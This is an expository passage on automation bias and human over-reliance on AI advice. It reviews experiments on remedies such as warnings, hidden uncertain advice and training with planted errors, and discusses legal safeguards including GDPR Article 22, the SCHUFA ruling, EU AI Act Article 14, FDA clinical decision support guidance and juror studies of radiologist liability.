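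Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the customised AI, because physicians with ordinary GPT-4 gained almost nothing on the same cases in Goh's trial. They may be right, but about a third of the physicians in Goh's trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in theirs. To find out how much the design mattered, researchers would have to randomise physicians between the customised and ordinary versions.

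### Warnings

A warning is much easier to introduce than a new procedure. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined they were clinicians and judged whether tissue samples showed a fictitious disease, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for 60 samples. In the first experiment, it was wrong about 10 of them, all with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

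The researchers told one group of students that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and gave a third group no figure.

| What students learned about the AI | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of sample after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
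| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The two statements mean the same thing. Students who heard about errors did best, but not significantly better than students who heard the other statement, and Vicente and Matute cite an earlier study by Kim and Song that found no difference between the two wordings. The clearest result was that students given no figure increasingly followed the AI's mistakes as the task went on, while students who had heard about errors stayed cautious.

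In the second experiment, with 198 online participants, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced these errors from about 30 to 17 per cent. People can learn a program's mistakes and repeat them when working alone, but the warning also reduced errors after the AI was switched off, from about 28 to 14 per cent. The third experiment added a group that never had the AI's help. This group made fewer errors than the participants who had received the warning, so the warning removed only part of the harm.

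The warnings did no apparent harm, since participants did just as well on samples where the AI was right. But the task was so easy that they could have ignored the AI and still got nearly everything right, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would make a doctor reject good advice on a case she finds difficult. A warning is most useful when people can easily check the evidence, as Skitka's students could with their gauges. If a doctor has no quick way to check the AI's answers, a warning that one in five is wrong doesn't help her identify the wrong ones.

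Knowing how often an AI fails may not be enough to prevent over-reliance either. Students who were given no figure for the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that 22 per cent of its recommendations had been wrong, close to the true 17 per cent, yet they followed its mistakes most often. The warning may have worked by prompting students to examine each sample themselves, rather than by correcting an inflated view of the AI's accuracy.

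### Effort and pay

People may accept a wrong answer because correcting it is more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them. Half only had to mark each figure as right or wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct value for any they marked wrong. The researchers scored each worker on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

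Having to type in the correct value made workers more likely to accept the figures they saw. They missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 for the other workers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. With a program that is usually right, requiring a typed correction could raise overall accuracy while letting through more of the program's mistakes.

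Courts and agencies, too, often make rejecting advice more work than accepting it, as Kentucky and Allegheny County did. To reduce over-reliance, an organisation would have to make accepting advice at least as much work as rejecting it.

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment on whether making students justify their choices in writing reduces uncritical use of an AI's suggestions. Each student received four sound and four flawed suggestions for improving a proposal, so the experiment can distinguish students who became more selective from those who just accepted fewer suggestions. A comparison group accepted or rejected each suggestion separately but wrote nothing. Most commercial writing tools let users accept all suggestions at once, so considering them one at a time could itself have a benefit, and the comparison group helps separate that benefit from the effect of writing.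 In everyday use, written reasons can become a formality, as the words "flight risk" did in Kentucky.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the workers a bonus of 75 pence, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no clear difference. It may have been too small or too hard to win, but many workers probably lacked knowledge rather than motivation. They caught 82 per cent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. In Vasconcelos's maze tasks, where anyone could check the answer with enough effort, money did affect over-reliance.

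Workers who were more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. Scepticism might reduce accuracy with a program that was wrong only one time in twenty, so a hospital should be wary of choosing its most sceptical doctors as reviewers because of this result.

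### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

General suspicion reduces accuracy because it applies to good advice as well as bad. If a program displayed a confidence level with each answer, a doctor could reserve her suspicion for the doubtful cases. This requires the program to be well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. A program calibrated at one hospital may be badly calibrated at another.

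Showing people an AI's confidence has had disappointing results so far. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI but did not make their final decisions more accurate. To improve on the AI's doubtful answers, people also need to know something it doesn't. Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant benefit from displaying confidence.

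A stronger measure is to hide the AI's uncertain advice. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI ranked X-rays better than 78 per cent of them did, yet radiologists were no more accurate on average with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about, leaving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure.

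Whether hiding advice helps depends on how well doctors do without it. The program that reads 900 of 1,000 adults' X-rays correctly might be unsure about 200 of them and right on only 140 of those. A doctor who accepts 96 per cent of its correct answers and catches 30 per cent of its mistakes would be right on about 152 of the 200. If she would read 80 per cent correctly on her own, hiding the advice would raise this to 160. But if these X-rays are hard for her too and she would read only 70 per cent correctly, hiding it would lower the number to 140.

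Bokov and colleagues cite research in which systems that read medical text gave more reliable answers when they could abstain from uncertain cases. This finding doesn't show what doctors do with the cases a system leaves to them. A doctor may take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong, which could lead to omission errors, as Alberdi found with computer-aided detection. When a system abstains, the screen should therefore make clear that it has no reliable answer.

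Showing advice only to doctors who feel unsure carries a different risk, because a doctor who is confident and wrong would never see the advice that could correct her. Confirmation bias makes such doctors hard to persuade, but some might change their minds if they saw the advice.

### Training with planted errors

Some laws require organisations to train the people who review AI decisions, so it matters what kind of training works. One option is to let people experience the system's mistakes during practice. Someone who has followed a wrong recommendation and then learned of the error may take the danger more seriously than someone who has only read about it.

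In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether people rely less on an automated aid if they have seen it fail during training. Their 24 participants used the aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control system. Those who had seen it fail later checked its advice more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training could reduce the risk of complacency but might not remove it. The experiment was small and did not involve decisions about patients or defendants.

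Seeing errors may do little to reduce over-reliance unless people recognise them. Half of Beck's workers started with three wrong figures and the other half with three correct ones, but this had no clear effect on how they handled the next seven. They apparently got no feedback, so a worker who missed the first three errors had no reason to become more careful.

Planting too many errors in training could make people rely on an AI too little. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less, and warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. Suppose a hospital trains radiologists with suggestions that are wrong 30 per cent of the time, then gives them a program that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The training improves their accuracy with the program only if it raises *w* by more than 19 points for each point that it lowers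 *r*. Trainers could reduce this risk by planting the kinds of mistake the program makes and telling trainees how rare those mistakes are in practice.

### Which remedies have been tested in real work

The direct tests of these remedies took place outside everyday work, and several did not involve professionals at all.

| Remedy | Participants in the main tests | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Clinicians and judges | Written or invented cases |
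| Order of human and AI judgement | Physicians | Written cases based on real patients |
| Withholding uncertain advice | Radiologists (the proposal itself is untested in their experiment) | Chest X-rays in an experiment |
| Cognitive forcing | Online participants | Choosing ingredients |
| Warnings | Students and online participants | Fictitious tissue samples |
| Effort and bonuses | Online workers | Checking emissions figures |
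| Training with planted errors | Volunteers | Simulated process control |

Professionals have used versions of some remedies in real work, but as part of a larger change. AI Consult gave Kenyan clinical officers something like a second opinion, and the Colorado social workers had training on their score's limits, but neither trial compared the same tool with and without the remedy. Kentucky's law encouraged working judges to rely on the tool, because they had to make the extra effort of justifying a decision to reject its recommendation.

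## Human review as a legal safeguard

Laws on decision-making software often let an institution use an imperfect tool as long as a person makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this approach in Loomis's case, letting judges keep seeing COMPAS scores but requiring written warnings with them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world that call for human involvement when governments use algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input, though none defines the word precisely.

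Such rules protect people only if the reviewer catches enough of the tool's mistakes or contributes something else of value.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that national or EU law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

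A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. It could also buy scores from another company, which could claim that it had made no decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the second arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. This was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

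SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender turned down a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

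The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have had to give her one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law authorises such scoring.

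In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the Court looked at *h*, the step from prediction to decision. If *h* does little more than pass on the score, the score counts as the decision, even if a bank employee signs the letter. But the Court did not say how much influence the score must have for the rule to apply. The rule clearly covers banks that almost always refuse people with low scores. It would probably not cover judges like those in Kentucky, who often rejected the recommendation, and many institutions fall between these cases.

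Settling the doubtful cases by counting overrides could encourage staff to make pointless ones. According to Green, European and British data protection authorities warn in their guidance that decisions should count as solely automated if staff agree with an algorithm too often. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a clerk rejects ten of its answers at random to show that she is involved. On average, she spoils nine right answers and corrects one wrong one, so 82 decisions are right instead of 90.

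### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 by setting out what the human overseer of a "high-risk" system must be able to do. High-risk systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The requirement does not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

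The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers whom the deployer (the organisation using the system) chooses must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

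Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, and it does not mention confirmation bias or people's tendency to distrust algorithms. A provider that wants to be sure of complying with Article 14 may therefore design its system to encourage overrides. If overseers then reject good advice, the deployer and the people it makes decisions about would suffer the consequences. In Utah, where judges refused release to most of the defendants for whom the tool recommended it, a warning about automation bias could have made matters worse. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this risk because they preferred human mistakes to handing decisions over to machines.

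Making people aware of automation bias may also do little to reduce it. Providers could try to meet the duty by just adding a notice to the manual. Warnings reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but participants could easily check the answer themselves. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, because its text requires oversight to be effective.

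Many of those measures are outside the provider's control. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but only the hospital can decide how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, which would require deployers to address the causes of automation bias that they control.

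A regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer was biased, because one wrong decision is not enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine records for signs of inattention. For example, an official who approved 200 recommendations in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

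Often it isn't clear what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from Langer and colleagues, a hiring program selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider has said that each group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, but the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer might accept the list anyway, because a difference of one person is weak evidence of unfairness. She may have over-relied on the program or used her judgement. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would decide the matter.

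Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police and border control where they consider a second check disproportionate. Wrongful arrests like those in Florida come from police use. The second check also adds less protection if both reviewers compare the same blurred picture with the same lookalike.

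### Changing what a system is for

The AI Act also has rules that affect off-label use. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider therefore can't rule out a use in the manual while promoting it in a brochure. Under such a rule, Northpointe's 2015 paper recommending COMPAS for sentencing would probably have helped define the tool's intended purpose, along with the company's field guide.

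Human oversight under Article 14 must address risks from a system's intended purpose and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider must consider some uses it did not intend. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk counts as its provider and must meet a provider's obligations, including testing and documenting the system for its new use.

The hospital whose doctors began using a phone-call score to decide whom to admit could become the score's provider under the Act, which lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. This would apply if the score was not high-risk when nurses used it to plan their calls. The rule is sensible because the hospital changed what the score is used for and has the patients on whom to test the new use.

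The rule is easiest to apply when managers announce the new use, but in the example nobody did. A regulator would have to decide when a habit becomes a change of purpose, and the hospital might not notice the habit until something went wrong. The rule is even harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because a doctor can use it for a different purpose with each question.

### The FDA and independent review

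In the United States, the possibility of human review helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, and issued another version on 29 January. To qualify, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet all four of these conditions:

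- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
- It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

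Programs that read mammograms don't meet the first condition, so they remain devices even if their output comes with a clear explanation. The fourth condition matters more for software that works from written records. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs.

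The guidance mentions both omission and commission errors, and says automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. The FDA therefore treats software for time-critical decisions as failing the fourth condition. For example, it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the program used the same facts to predict trouble within 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained where it draws the line between these cases.

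The evidence on time pressure is less clear than the guidance suggests. In Rosbach's experiment, a timer didn't make pathologists abandon correct answers more often, but it did make their errors larger. The FDA's rule is still reasonable, because a doctor with no time to check a recommendation can't review it independently.

The safeguard is weak in the cases where she does have time. The fourth condition requires only that the software be meant to let her review the basis of its advice. It doesn't require that she do so, or that the review help her catch mistakes. She can look up a test result, but if the advice comes from a statistical model, she can't tell from a description of the training data whether the model is wrong about this patient. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability in some cases. In Qazi's trial, doctors trained in AI literacy still did worse when ChatGPT's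 suggestions contained serious mistakes. So a company can sell exempt software without showing the FDA that it is accurate, on the assumption that doctors will notice its mistakes.

### Whether reviewers can do what the law expects

Green argues that human review is not a reliable safeguard for government algorithms. A ban on "solely" automated decisions does little, because an agency can add a person who approves everything. Giving officials discretion does not solve the problem if they override algorithms in the wrong cases, as many studies suggest they do. Requiring "meaningful" review has not worked much better, because explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

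He thinks the difficulty is built into the job. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Some training and better design may help, but he doubts they can remove the difficulty. He also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without COMPAS, but a score is useful only if it changes some sentences.

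Green's second objection is that human review protects the people who chose the algorithm from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers had investigated badly, but others had decided to buy the system and use it in a city with a large Black population, even though such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces.

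Later research supports part of Green's case. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But the judge in Dane County did better than the tool would have alone, and the social workers in Colorado seem to have made good use of facts their score left out. Green himself cites the finding that screeners in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. A fairer conclusion is that some reviewers can correct an algorithm, but legislators rarely ask for evidence that the reviewers they rely on can do so.

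One objection to Green is that people know things the model doesn't, which is a good reason for review when it is true. A social worker who has just heard the allegation has new information, while a judge in Utah who saw only a file had much less to add. Green answers that if an algorithm omits something essential, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it. That is too strict for facts nobody can list in advance, such as a grandmother having just moved in with the family. He acknowledges the argument, which he attributes to Reuben Binns, that treating people justly as individuals takes human judgement.

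Another argument for human review is that someone should have to answer for the decision. A judge gives reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn her ruling. This accountability has value even if she predicts no better than the algorithm. But she can answer only for what she controlled. If the county bought a poor tool and gave her two minutes per case, holding her responsible does not fix either problem.

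A right to contest a decision may be the strongest reason to keep a human reviewer, because it makes the reviewer's job easier. She no longer has to guess which of a thousand scores is wrong. Someone can tell her about an error and bring evidence, such as papers showing that a debt belongs to another person with the same name. But as Green notes, many people don't know they can object or can't afford to, and by the time a reviewer corrects a mistake, the person affected may already have lost the loan or benefit.

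Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any proposed human review works, and then obtain public approval. Sweden's MASAI trial produced roughly this kind of evidence, because it tested the radiologists and the AI together. Meeting this requirement would be slow and expensive for small agencies, and it could delay tools that are better than the unaided decisions they replace. But the requirement would put the burden of proof on the institution that chooses the tool.

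### How jurors judge a radiologist who contradicts an AI

Courts can also influence how professionals use AI by deciding who pays for a mistake. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the paper, 282 participants acted as jurors and read about a hypothetical malpractice case in which a radiologist missed a bleed on a scan that an AI had flagged as abnormal.

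In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and nearly 75 per cent of participants given that version said the radiologist had breached the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist also read the scan before seeing the flag, and 53 per cent said so, although the mistake and the harm were the same. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. That explanation is odd here, since the radiologist had disagreed with the machine. Jurors may have thought that two readings showed more care.

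The experiment can't predict verdicts, because real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another. It also covers only one kind of mistake. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, reports that nobody yet knows whether reading first would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality too.

Even so, the result shows why a radiologist might follow an AI she believes is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess's model of judges also applies to her. Suppose a needless follow-up scan does 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 49. She should order the scan if the chance of a bleed is above 1 / (1 + 49), or 2 per cent. If she also expects a personal penalty of 50 units for missing a bleed that the AI flagged, her cut-off falls to 1 / (1 + 49 + 50), or 1 per cent. She will then scan patients whose chance of a bleed is between 1 and 2 per cent, for whom the expected harm of a scan outweighs the benefit.

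If the radiologist recorded her reading before seeing the AI's answer, that penalty would be smaller, so she could trust her own judgement more often. Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong might have a similar effect, since AJMC reports that jurors who knew its error rate were more likely to side with the radiologist. Hospitals therefore have a legal reason to make radiologists read first, although deciding first did not clearly improve accuracy in Everett's trial.

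A hospital that recorded both readings could also count how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse, once later tests had shown which patients had a bleed. Regulators enforcing Article 14 would need the same figures. But the figures would mean little if radiologists, knowing that the first reading was mainly there to protect them in court, clicked "normal" after a glance and waited for the flag.
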